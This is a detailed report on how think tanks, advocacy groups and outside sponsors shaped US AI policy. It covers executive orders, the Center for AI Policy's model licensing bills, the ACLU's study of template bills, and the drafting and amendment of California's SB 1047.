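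California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, used the same 10^26 threshold. The evidence of influence in Congress is much weaker. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions two texts that resemble Alstott's third recommendation. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers security testing of frontier models. By then testing before release had many supporters, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence of where either text came from.

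The Trump White House revived some of the ideas in Biden's order. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Trump's AI team was close to adopting many Biden-era policies it had once criticised. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, and the Congressional Research Service found some of its tasks similar to those in Biden's order. Under the new order, the government asks developers for up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, receive it. The government uses classified tests of models' cyberattack capabilities to decide which ones are covered, whereas Biden's order went by the number of operations used to train a model.

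Participation under the order is voluntary. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the order built the framework a workable system would need but failed to make it mandatory. The administration has nonetheless acted more forcefully at least once, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. Alstott had wanted a regular review process for such decisions.

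### Ben Buchanan's loan to the White House

Lending staff raises a different problem from drafting, because the government knows who is writing its policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes one such loan, using records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. While Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, he brought in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's CyberAI project, to help with AI policy.

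Buchanan later became known for work on the restrictions that kept the most advanced AI chips from China. Semafor called him one of the "key architects" of that policy. The Examiner linked CSET, which Moskovitz's money funded, to Anthropic, which took an investment from him in 2021 and later urged the Trump administration to keep controls on chip exports.

Several facts weaken this chain. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers funded the loan, unlike a Horizon fellowship in the Senate. Anthropic was only just starting when Buchanan entered the White House, and its letter to the new administration came in 2025, years after the loan. Buchanan's project at CSET also had money from other sources. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million for CyberAI over two years from November 2019.

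The Examiner conceded that ties to CSET did not mean the think tank or its donors were dictating anyone's views. Buchanan replied that he had taken leave from a professorship, had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules", and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said that Congress passed the law to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

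This answers the charge that donors directed Buchanan, but critics can argue more persuasively that a donor can affect policy without instructing anyone, by helping to build the group from which officials hire. Matheny told an effective altruism conference in 2017 that there was "low-hanging fruit" for the movement in government jobs, and that even fairly junior positions could bring "incredible influence". He also recommended working from outside, through think tanks and government contractors. Open Philanthropy then paid to launch a think tank under Matheny, who recruited from it once he was in office.

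A former Defense Department official went further, telling Fox News anonymously that Matheny had deliberately placed people who shared a fearful view of AI throughout government. RAND answered that Matheny values a wide range of views and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service. The speech is good evidence of what Matheny hoped for in 2017, but much weaker evidence of why he hired any particular person, and Buchanan was well qualified for the job.

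Researchers with very different views have had similar opportunities. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile, names Dean Ball as the main drafter of Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan and lists him as a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and an executive at OpenAI. So critics of both administrations now complain that a few people move between think tanks, companies and the White House.

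### Drafting advice in 2025 and 2026

More institutes now comment on the details of proposed rules, such as which agency should run a test and what power it should use. The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank of legal researchers, specialises in such questions. Most of this advice reaches officials privately, so its effect is hard to judge.

In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to the White House while officials were preparing what became Executive Order 14409. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argued that Congress should eventually create a dedicated agency. Until then, ARI wanted the administration to rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology that already had testing agreements with leading developers. It said CAISI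 should at least support evaluations, guide the methods and contribute to standards. ARI also suggested ways to make the oversight enforceable immediately.

The order Trump signed a few weeks later took a different approach on both points. It gave the classified testing to the National Security Agency and other security and White House offices. CAISI's parent institute shares responsibility only for a second framework, led by the Treasury, on how companies disclose their models. Both frameworks are voluntary. ARI may have won smaller points or helped prevent something it liked less, but its advice had little visible effect on who should test or whether companies must take part.

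Think tanks kept trying to improve the order after Trump signed it. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed ways to strengthen it, arguing that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith". By then the White House was moving further from mandatory rules. On 29 September it had issued another executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Groups that wanted binding requirements had to turn to Congress and the states.

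## Model bills offered to Congress and the states

A group that wants binding rules on AI can write a complete model bill, including the definitions, penalties and enforcement clauses. If it only makes recommendations, someone else has to draft those parts.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together businesses and mostly conservative state legislators, offers a typical template in its *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act*. Square brackets mark where a state fills in the name of its legislature, the relevant committees and the deadlines. The bill creates an AI office under the attorney general and lets companies apply for up to a year's relief from state rules while they test a product, with one possible extension. A legislator would still need a lawyer to check the text, because the definitions place the testing programme in section 4 and the relief agreements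 in section 6, when they are actually in sections 6 and 8.

A model bill appeals most to legislators with few aides, but the reasons to refuse one are more political. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, found that congressional staff very often asked what some other group thought of a proposal, because most offices want to back bills that can pass. They are therefore less likely to take up a template that no other group supports. Green-Lowe also guessed that the average staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that is even roughly right, few staffers will read a long bill on frontier models unless their boss is already interested.

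### The Center for AI Policy's first bill

The Center for AI Policy wrote the AI safety community's most ambitious model bill. The center started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Its first funding came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, according to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*. Because it was an action fund, it could openly lobby Congress for its own bill.

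The group posted its bill on 11 March 2024 and linked it to the action plan of Gladstone AI, the firm that wrote the State Department-funded report on AI risk (Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024)). It formally launched the bill on 9 April. The bill would create a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to regulate AI systems that posed potential risks (Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024)).

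Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2024), a section-by-section reading by a writer who follows AI closely, describes four tiers of model:

- **Low concern:** the final training run used fewer than 10^24 operations. The developer has no duties.
- **Medium concern:** the run used at least 10^24 operations. The developer registers its plan before training and tests the model every month. If the model scores 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks, the developer must stop training and report it.
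- **High concern:** the model has an ability that could pose a major security risk, or is close to the frontier. The developer needs permits.
- **Extremely high concern:** the agency has twelve months to define this tier and thirty to decide when anyone may release such a model. It would consider, among other things, whether the developer had mathematical proof that the system was safe, which Mowshowitz thought no developer could supply.

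The bill required separate permits for high-concern work with hardware, for training a model, for possessing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for releasing it. Each permit covered one set of chips, one model or one group of users. A company that enlarged its computing cluster, trained a new model on it and offered the model to the public would therefore apply four times. Developers of specialised systems, such as weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a form shorter than two pages.

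A randomly chosen panel of three human officials, called "AI judges", would decide each application within 60 days. They would score it on factors including the applicant's reputation and its record of predicting what its models could do. Mowshowitz disliked this part because a company could spend a fortune on a model without knowing what score it needed to release it, and because officials could favour companies they already trusted. Critics of licensing had raised the same worry in 2023, and the bill's text supported it.

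The bill told officials to weigh the benefits of openly published models fairly. But its list of factors also included whether a developer could trace a model's users and shut the model down, which a developer can't do once anyone can download it. Mowshowitz, who favours such limits, concluded that no high-concern model with open weights could reasonably pass.

The agency would also track high-performance AI chips. People harmed by a model could sue its developer without proving negligence, and the developer could not argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Anyone who trained a model after the agency refused a permit would face 10 to 25 years in prison, while someone who improved a frontier model without applying for one would face at most a year. Mowshowitz pointed out that this rewarded companies for not applying. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year without Congress's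 approval, and could then seize model weights or halt all frontier development.

### How people received it

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an unconstitutional system of prior restraint. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes most AI regulation, called it the most authoritarian technology bill of his career.

As evidence, Chilson cited the bill's passage on reissuing rules that Congress has struck down. Congress can strike down an agency's new rule, and the agency may not then reissue one that is substantially the same. Under the Center's bill, a rule would count as different if the agency changed one important threshold or consequence by 20 percent. If Congress struck down a rule with a $1 million fine, the agency could reissue it with a $1.2 million fine. The bill would also have made it hard for courts to loosen any rule that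 made the definitions stricter. Mowshowitz defended much of the bill but agreed that the 20 percent clause should go.

Mowshowitz otherwise considered the proposal serious and carefully designed, though too strict in places. An acquaintance who had experience getting political work done, though not on AI, read it independently and called it "a very good v1". The acquaintance's main objection was that an existing agency could start work sooner than a new one.

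Mowshowitz also thought the 10^24 threshold, a hundredth of the figure in Biden's executive order, was too low. A leading chip can theoretically perform 10^15 operations per second. At half that speed, a training run would take about 560,000 chip-hours to reach the threshold, which would cost about $1.1 million if the company rented chips at $2 an hour. Many firms far from the frontier could have afforded that.

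On the day of the launch, Politico Pro reported that the bill had no congressional sponsor, as quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). A year later, Green-Lowe was still explaining to donors why no powerful member had taken it up.

### The 2025 version

The Center published a second bill on 29 April 2025, three months after Trump revoked Biden's order. Green-Lowe described it as more Republican-friendly because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. The table draws on his account, Mowshowitz's reading of the first bill, and the Center for AI Policy's announcement of the second (2025).

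| | April 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Duties from 10^24 operations, permits for dangerous or near-frontier models | General-purpose models only, and no developer that spends under $1 billion on training |
| Who checks safety | Panels of government "AI judges" | Private auditors, whose work a new federal office reviews |
| Permits | Hardware, training, weights and release | Release, once an auditor has confirmed the safeguards |
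| Hardware | Government tracks high-performance chips | Security and customer checks at large data centres; reports from wholesalers that sell at least 100 AI chips in a quarter |
| Private lawsuits | Broad right to sue, with possible punitive damages | Only for groups with at least $1 billion in tangible damage |
| Emergency powers | President may act for up to a year | Set procedures, with compensation for innocent parties |

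The $1 billion floor removed the objection about small firms, but training a model of given ability gets cheaper over time, so increasingly capable models would fall outside the law unless Congress kept lowering the floor. The new version also kept the feature that opponents disliked most, a federal office that could stop a company from releasing its product.

The Center for AI Policy admitted that even this bill was ambitious for Congress in 2025. In *Model Legislation*, it called the bill roughly the minimum needed for "a reasonable shot at survival", but invited offices to take any part they liked and said it didn't mind who got the credit. Its tone had changed since the first bill, which Green-Lowe's *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* had urged Congress to pass swiftly and in full.

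By May 2025 Green-Lowe had stopped measuring success by whether the bill passed that year or the next. He thought Congress had been ready to act in the spring of 2023, when prominent people warned about AI, but the safety movement had no concrete bill to offer and no lobbyists to promote one. He wanted staffers to know and trust a plan before some disaster made them want it. This strategy is reasonable but hard to evaluate from outside, because a group waiting for a disaster looks much the same as one that Congress is ignoring.

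### Three edits and an empty bank account

The Center's clearest successes were much smaller than its bill. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Green-Lowe reported that three senior members' offices had accepted the Center's edits to their own AI bills. Some edits gave a safety office more power or protected the financial independence of its officials. None of the three bills passed. He declined to name the offices because naming them would breach Washington norms, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

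The Center was also the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill that would have spent $5 million on customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA.

In May 2025 the group with the strictest bill had about $150,000 left and needed at least $1.6 million a year. Eight funders had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, whose money critics often described as the force behind every demand for strict AI law.

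The Center closed later in 2025. Green-Lowe blamed donors' preference for research over advocacy. A former employee partly agreed but thought the group's own mistakes had mattered too. It had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and disagreements about direction had helped drive out two of its founders. Several funders had told Green-Lowe that other projects looked more promising, which fits either explanation.

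### Templates from business and civil rights groups

Other groups had more success getting legislators to introduce their text. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University measured how much more in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025). The study compared 1,804 federal and state bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, with three templates.

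One of the three model bills was ALEC's. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law released another, the Online Civil Rights Act, in December 2023. It would ban algorithmic discrimination, let individuals sue, and require an independent audit before release if harm is plausible. Workday reportedly wrote the third. The company had a direct commercial interest because it sells human resources software, which employers use to make decisions about job applicants. Reporters at Recorded Future News obtained Workday's template and in early 2024 found similar language in six state bills.

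The researchers split every bill into sentences and scored how closely each sentence matched one in a template. They called a bill "highly similar" if at least ten of the template's sentences, each of ten words or more, scored 80 percent or higher.

| Template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) | Where the similar bills appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress (5), Illinois, New York and Massachusetts (2 each), Washington (1) |
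| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois (3), California (2), New York, Washington, Oklahoma and Rhode Island (1 each) |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah (1 each) |

That makes at most 25 similar bills, or about 1.4 percent of the total. Copying has been far more common on other subjects. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that over eight years legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from templates, and that more than 2,100 had become law. The two findings aren't directly comparable, because the reporters searched for a much larger set of templates.

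The ACLU method also misses some borrowing. The researchers shortened the 245 longest bills to the passages around AI terms, leaving an average of 23 percent of the text. A legislator who copied only one definition or threshold would not reach ten sentences. The researchers also did not test the Center for AI Policy's bills, so it is still unknown whether anyone copied them.

### Who copied whom

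A high similarity score doesn't show which text came first. Four of the bills that resemble the Lawyers' Committee's template, the *Online Civil Rights Act*, date from 2023. The committee didn't release the template until that December, so most of the four probably weren't copied from it. They probably share a source with it, because the *Online Civil Rights Act* openly adapts the federal privacy bill that stalled in the House in 2022 and takes ideas from several other proposals.

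ALEC finalised its template in August 2024, after Utah's AI law had taken effect on 1 May (*Utah and Colorado Have New Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2024)). The Utah law created an AI policy office and a "learning laboratory" that could offer companies regulatory relief. If this was the Utah bill that the researchers matched to ALEC's template, ALEC copied Utah and then offered the result to other states.

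The best evidence of a template's influence comes from Congress. Pham and colleagues found that the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of September 2024 followed the Lawyers' Committee text almost sentence by sentence, in the same order, but omitted its data security section. The Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU both endorsed the bill, so the ACLU had a stake in one of the templates it was studying. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a 2025 successor.

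After the press coverage, the number of bills similar to Workday's template fell from five to one, though the 2025 count covers less than four months. The researchers suggest that publicity and organised opposition may have contributed to the fall. A company's name on a draft can evidently become a reason to avoid it, whereas a civil rights group usually wants people to know that it wrote the text.

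### The first Texas bill and the Future of Privacy Forum

The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank on data protection, supported a working group of state lawmakers instead of publishing a template. The group developed AI legislation together before the 2025 sessions, so even before the text was finished, there were lawmakers in several states who might introduce it.

In 2025 Senator Cruz opened an inquiry into the forum. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* describes the forum as "a key player" in the first version of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. That version would have required companies to test certain AI systems before using them and made developers broadly liable for algorithmic discrimination. Cruz wanted to know whether federal grants had helped pay for the forum's work in the states. He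 also objected that the forum had retitled an old press release about those grants to remove a reference to Biden's executive order.

The forum had described itself as a "neutral facilitator" for the lawmakers. A month before Cruz wrote, it stopped supporting the working group because it did not want "misperceptions" about the group to affect its wider mission. Cruz suspected that Trump's orders against "equity" grants were the real reason.

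The retitled press release suggests that the forum was worried about its political position. But in his announcement, Cruz did not identify any passage of the Texas bill that the forum had written, or any grant money spent on the bill. An organisation that is neutral among the lawmakers it brings together can still influence the result through the experts it invites and the drafts it circulates. Texas enacted a much narrower law in June 2025, so much of any influence the forum had on the first version did not last.

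### Why some text gets used

Legislators seem to prefer text that another legislator has already put forward. Such text has already survived negotiation, and a staffer can easily find out who supports it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a long draft that Representatives Trahan and Obernolte released in June 2026, includes provisions from several bipartisan bills. For frontier models, the draft would turn the main safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

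On 23 July the two members and four cosponsors introduced the draft's frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). Parts of it resemble the Center for AI Policy's second bill. The act would require the largest developers to hire outside verifiers licensed by the government. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours, and the report could lead to an emergency order (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). But no public evidence connects the two texts, and the auditing requirement more likely came from the state laws.

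The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), proposed by Senator Romney and several colleagues, would have put an AI Safety Review Office inside an existing department, Commerce, as Mowshowitz's acquaintance had advised. It aimed mainly at weapons of mass destruction, a narrower target than the Center's. Although the bill had sponsors, Congress did not pass it either.

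How much a bill demands of companies probably matters as much as who sponsors it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found four measures that recur in American and foreign legislation on frontier models. They include safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessment, which are all less demanding for a company than having to get a permit.

Some newer model bills are narrower. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) offered safety advocates transparency rules and industry a three-year "learning period" without a patchwork of state regulations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, limited its *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026) to who pays when a frontier model causes harm.

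The government eventually did something close to licensing without using anyone's bill. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos model and a related one. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the emerging system de facto licensing. Mythos's hacking abilities had caused roughly the kind of alarm that Green-Lowe had wanted a bill ready for, but his group had closed the year before, and the administration could act under powers it already had.

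## How three groups sponsored California's SB 1047

The Center for AI Policy never found a member of Congress to introduce its bill, but three groups with a similar aim had more success in California. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 there in February 2024 and publicly listed its outside sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

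### What an outside sponsor does

A sponsor's lobbyists do much of the work of a legislator's staff. They draft text, research the subject and find witnesses, often before any legislator has agreed to carry the bill, according to *Interest groups often write legislation*, Rosenhall's 2013 review in the Sacramento Bee. A union lobbyist told Rosenhall that the union writes a fact sheet and then goes door to door looking for a legislator, ideally a committee chair. The Legislature's lawyers sometimes unofficially draft bills for powerful groups at public expense, KQED reported in *Details Hidden on Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential Groups*.

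No rule requires anyone to disclose a bill's sponsor. Legislators volunteer the name on a background form, and committee staff put it in their analysis, according to KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*. The word "sponsor" has no legal meaning, so an office can decide that a bill has no sponsor. Senator Jerry Hill said he didn't take sponsored bills. But his 2013 bill on substitutes for biological drugs had several paragraphs almost identical to bills in Indiana, North Dakota and Virginia. Legislators there said the drug companies Genentech and Amgen had brought them the text.

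Journalists and one academic have counted the bills that do list a sponsor. The San Jose Mercury News covered two sessions, according to California Healthline's *Lobbyists Sponsor Almost 40% of Bills in Calif. Legislature* and the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* gives success rates for 2013–14, and the journal article *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022) has the longest series.

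| Session | Counted by | Bills that list a sponsor | How those bills fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2014 | *Groups as Lawmakers* | 40% | over 60% of all new laws |
| 2007–08 | Mercury News | 39% | about half became law, against 20% of bills that lawmakers wrote alone |
| 2009–10 | Mercury News | 37% | more than half of all bills signed |
| 2011–12 | Sacramento Bee | 27% | about 60% became law, roughly double the rate for other bills |
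| 2013–14 | KQED | 15% | 67% became law, against 43% of all bills |

Most of the apparent fall from 39 to 15 percent is probably due to concealment. A legislator's chief of staff told KQED that offices had learned from the Mercury News's 2010 articles to stop identifying so many sponsors. KQED's search for variations of "sponsored by" may also have missed analyses that only put "(sponsor)" after a name in the list of supporters.

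The long-run figures imply that a bill with a listed sponsor was a little over twice as likely to become law as one without. *Groups as Lawmakers* still found a link when it compared otherwise similar bills. But sponsors presumably prefer bills they expect to pass, and some legislators write a bill and then recruit a popular sponsor to improve its chances. A sponsor therefore probably helps, but less than the raw numbers suggest.

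### Wiener's first version

Wiener took an interest in AI risk before any of the three sponsors appears in the public record. The fullest account of how he became interested is on the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill and relied largely on anonymous people in the campaign for it. By that account, the author's former girlfriend was asked to explain AI risk to Wiener, a state senator, and planned what to say on the drive to his office. A few months later she heard that he had taken what she said seriously and was thinking about how to help. The New York Times, which the blog quotes, traced the idea for the bill to "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where Wiener met young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists in 2023.

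Both accounts may be true. Either way, people first persuaded a legislator and groups then offered him help, so persuasion describes the first stage and legislative subsidy describes the second.

In September 2023 Wiener published SB 294, an "intent bill", which states what the Legislature means to do and invites comments but contains no working law. Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* sets out its main parts:

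- Developers of frontier models, identified by the computing power they used, would disclose which dangers they tested for and how they would respond to warning signs.
- A reviewing body would assess these plans and carry out audits where needed.
- Developers who failed to take precautions would be liable for foreseeable harm.
- Cloud companies would check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a frontier model.
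- The state would build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies.

The announcement names only one organisation that Wiener's office had consulted, the Alignment Research Center. Its founder, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who later joined the federal AI Safety Institute, said that companies could remove most of the risk if they had "clear policies for looking for early warning signs" of dangerous abilities and reacted appropriately. That is close to a definition of a safety framework, so the central idea of SB 1047 was published five months before the bill and came at least partly from AI safety researchers.

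### What each sponsor brought

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which was founded by AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and organised the 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Astral Codex Ten guesses that the fund contributed technical expertise. The fund is the most likely source of the detailed safety provisions that Wiener added after SB 294, but no public document shows who wrote which clause.

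Some evidence suggests that the sponsors worked on the bill's wording. In June 2024, staff of the Assembly's privacy committee found a badly drafted exemption and explained what "the author and sponsors" had meant by it. Staff would have little reason to ask an ordinary supporter what a clause was for.

Encode Justice, a group founded by teenagers, mainly contributed supporters. Its president, Sneha Revanur, was pleased to see "youth input embedded" in the bill. Late in the campaign, the group recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on Trump's AI plan, complained that some of these actors dismissed catastrophic risk and just disliked AI. His point about their motives is fair, but legislators tend to count supporters without asking why they support a bill.

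Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, had a different worry. It told the Senate that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and could favour some customers over others. In a February press release, the group argued that people with brilliant ideas lacked the money and computing power to pursue them (Economic Security California Action, 2024). Meta planned to acquire 350,000 AI chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68.

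Astral Codex Ten says Economic Security came up with CalCompute, and that "apparently someone made some kind of deal" to combine the group's wishes with those of the safety groups. That is doubtful, because CalCompute was already in the earlier bill SB 294, whose announcement credits a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud and doesn't mention Economic Security. The group may have been advising Wiener before SB 294, or it may have adopted the idea from that bill.

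Economic Security has a stronger claim to the pricing rules, which would have made cloud companies and frontier developers publish uniform prices and stop discriminating between customers. The rules were not in the SB 294 announcement but were in the one that introduced SB 1047, Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. Economic Security was also the sponsor that defended them before the Senate.

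The alliance got Economic Security's proposals into one of the year's most prominent bills. It gave the safety groups a partner from outside their small field and a good answer to anyone who said that their bill would protect large companies. CalCompute appealed even to Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the rest of the bill. After the veto, Wiener included CalCompute in his next AI bill, with Encode and Economic Security again among the sponsors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)*.

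SB 1047 required a state department to hire consultants to plan the cluster, which did not yet exist, and allowed private donations to help pay for it. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but warned that the donations would probably come from the companies the state was about to regulate.

### The provisions and their sources

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill as it stood in March 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with similar performance. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability". This meant the ability to help cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or the same amount of damage through crimes the model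 committed on its own. The definition also included comparable threats.

A developer that could rule out such abilities had to certify this under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most other duties. Other developers could still train their models, but needed strong cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. They then had to test the finished model. If the danger remained, they could release the model with safeguards, unless there was still an unreasonable risk that someone could use it to cause one of these disasters.

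The attorney general could sue over violations. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

Several of these provisions had a visible source:

| Provision | Earlier source |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | President Biden's executive order of October 2023 |
| Cost floor of $100 million, added later | Wiener's estimate in February of what 10^26 operations would cost |
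| Customer checks by cloud companies | SB 294; the order had a similar rule for foreign customers only |
| Safety protocol | SB 294 and the Alignment Research Center; the testing promises that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 |
| Shutdown duty | None in SB 294's announcement, the order or the companies' promises |
| Outside audits | SB 294's reviewing body, then the Future of Life Institute's request for compulsory audits |
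| Whistleblower protection | None in SB 294's announcement; in the bill by March 2024 |

Wiener said that the largest models so far had used about 10^25 operations and did not yet have the dangerous abilities, but that tests showed warning signs. He argued that it was therefore sensible to set the threshold ten times higher and test any model that reached it. If RAND influenced the threshold in Biden's order, it also indirectly influenced California's bill.

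The whistleblower clause barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who took concerns to the attorney general. In June, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter on the same subject, which added support for the clause but was not its origin. The Assembly's privacy committee quoted the letter at the start of its analysis, and Wiener agreed to work on broader protection.

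### Who changed the text

Legislative staff shaped the bill at least as visibly as the sponsors did. In April the Senate's analysts called some of its terms "arguably overly vague", particularly a duty to follow all relevant industry best practices, and Wiener promised to clarify them. By early June the bill had the $100 million cost floor, and opponents conceded that recent amendments had taken "important steps" for open-source developers.

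The largest rewrite came on 18 June. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists the changes and usually gives the reason:

- **The exemption for safe models disappeared.** The California Chamber of Commerce had complained of a "catch-22", because a developer had to judge a model's safety before the model existed. The Senate's staff had already answered that a developer who couldn't judge could still train under safeguards. The Assembly committee accepted the complaint and solved the problem by making every covered developer follow the safety rules, which was hardly what the Chamber wanted.
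- **The shutdown duty shrank.** Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, had objected that they couldn't switch off other people's copies. The new text applied only to copies that the developer controlled.
- **Outside audits became compulsory from 2028.** The Future of Life Institute had asked for this in April, and the Senate's staff had suggested something similar.
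- **A new state office could adjust the compute threshold from 2027.** The committee put the office under a five-member board, with seats for industry, academia and the open-source community. Only the Legislature could change the $100 million floor.
- **Two loopholes closed.** Under the old wording, a developer might have escaped its duties by copying a model onto other machines, or by owning the computing cluster that trained it.

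The bill's wording changed again before the final votes. The June text had required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that a developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model. The later text, quoted in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), asked for "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks. A developer that took sensible precautions and still suffered a disaster would have had a better defence under the later text. Courts would also have found this standard familiar, because California law already holds people responsible for a lack of ordinary care.

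The bill would have required yearly audits from January 2026, according to Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that someone who adapted another company's model would have taken on a developer's duties only after spending at least $10 million.

Anthropic, a company that the bill would regulate, influenced the late changes. Astral Codex Ten says that the company hesitated over an earlier version and came out in support after Wiener took its feedback into account, but doesn't say which changes it got. The Chamber of Commerce also had a documented influence on the text.

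### The case against the bill

Chamber of Progress told the Senate that the bill made developers "engage in speculative fiction" about machines out of control. The Judiciary Committee's staff replied that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, had endorsed the bill, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement. These endorsements and signatures show that serious people were worried, but not how likely a disaster was. Wiener's argument about warning signs was better, because it can make sense to test for a danger without being sure that it exists. The objection also looks weaker now for cyberattacks, since the federal government made Anthropic withdraw a model with advanced hacking abilities two years later.

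The Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, said that the threshold would be obsolete within a year, that it burdened large but harmless models, and that it missed "small but malicious" ones. The Assembly committee's staff partly agreed. They thought that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous and that one trained with 10^26 might turn out harmless, so they wanted an office that could adjust the threshold.

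Other critics thought California was the wrong place to act. The technology think tank ITIF argued in *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) that the bill undermined better federal work, and the trade associations wanted the state to wait for the federal AI Safety Institute. Wiener replied that Congress was paralysed and that the future of Biden's order was in doubt. President Trump revoked the order less than a year after Wiener introduced SB 1047.

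The open-source objection was the hardest to answer. The June amendments dealt with the "kill switch", but before releasing a model, a developer still had to guard against dangers from modified copies as well as from the original. Under the June text, this responsibility passed to whoever modified the model only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the training threshold for a covered model.

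The Assembly committee's staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety over such a wide range. They cited leaked, possibly unreliable figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. OpenAI says that additional training with about 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer, can begin to change a model's behaviour. A developer can watch for such changes and block them if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the model.

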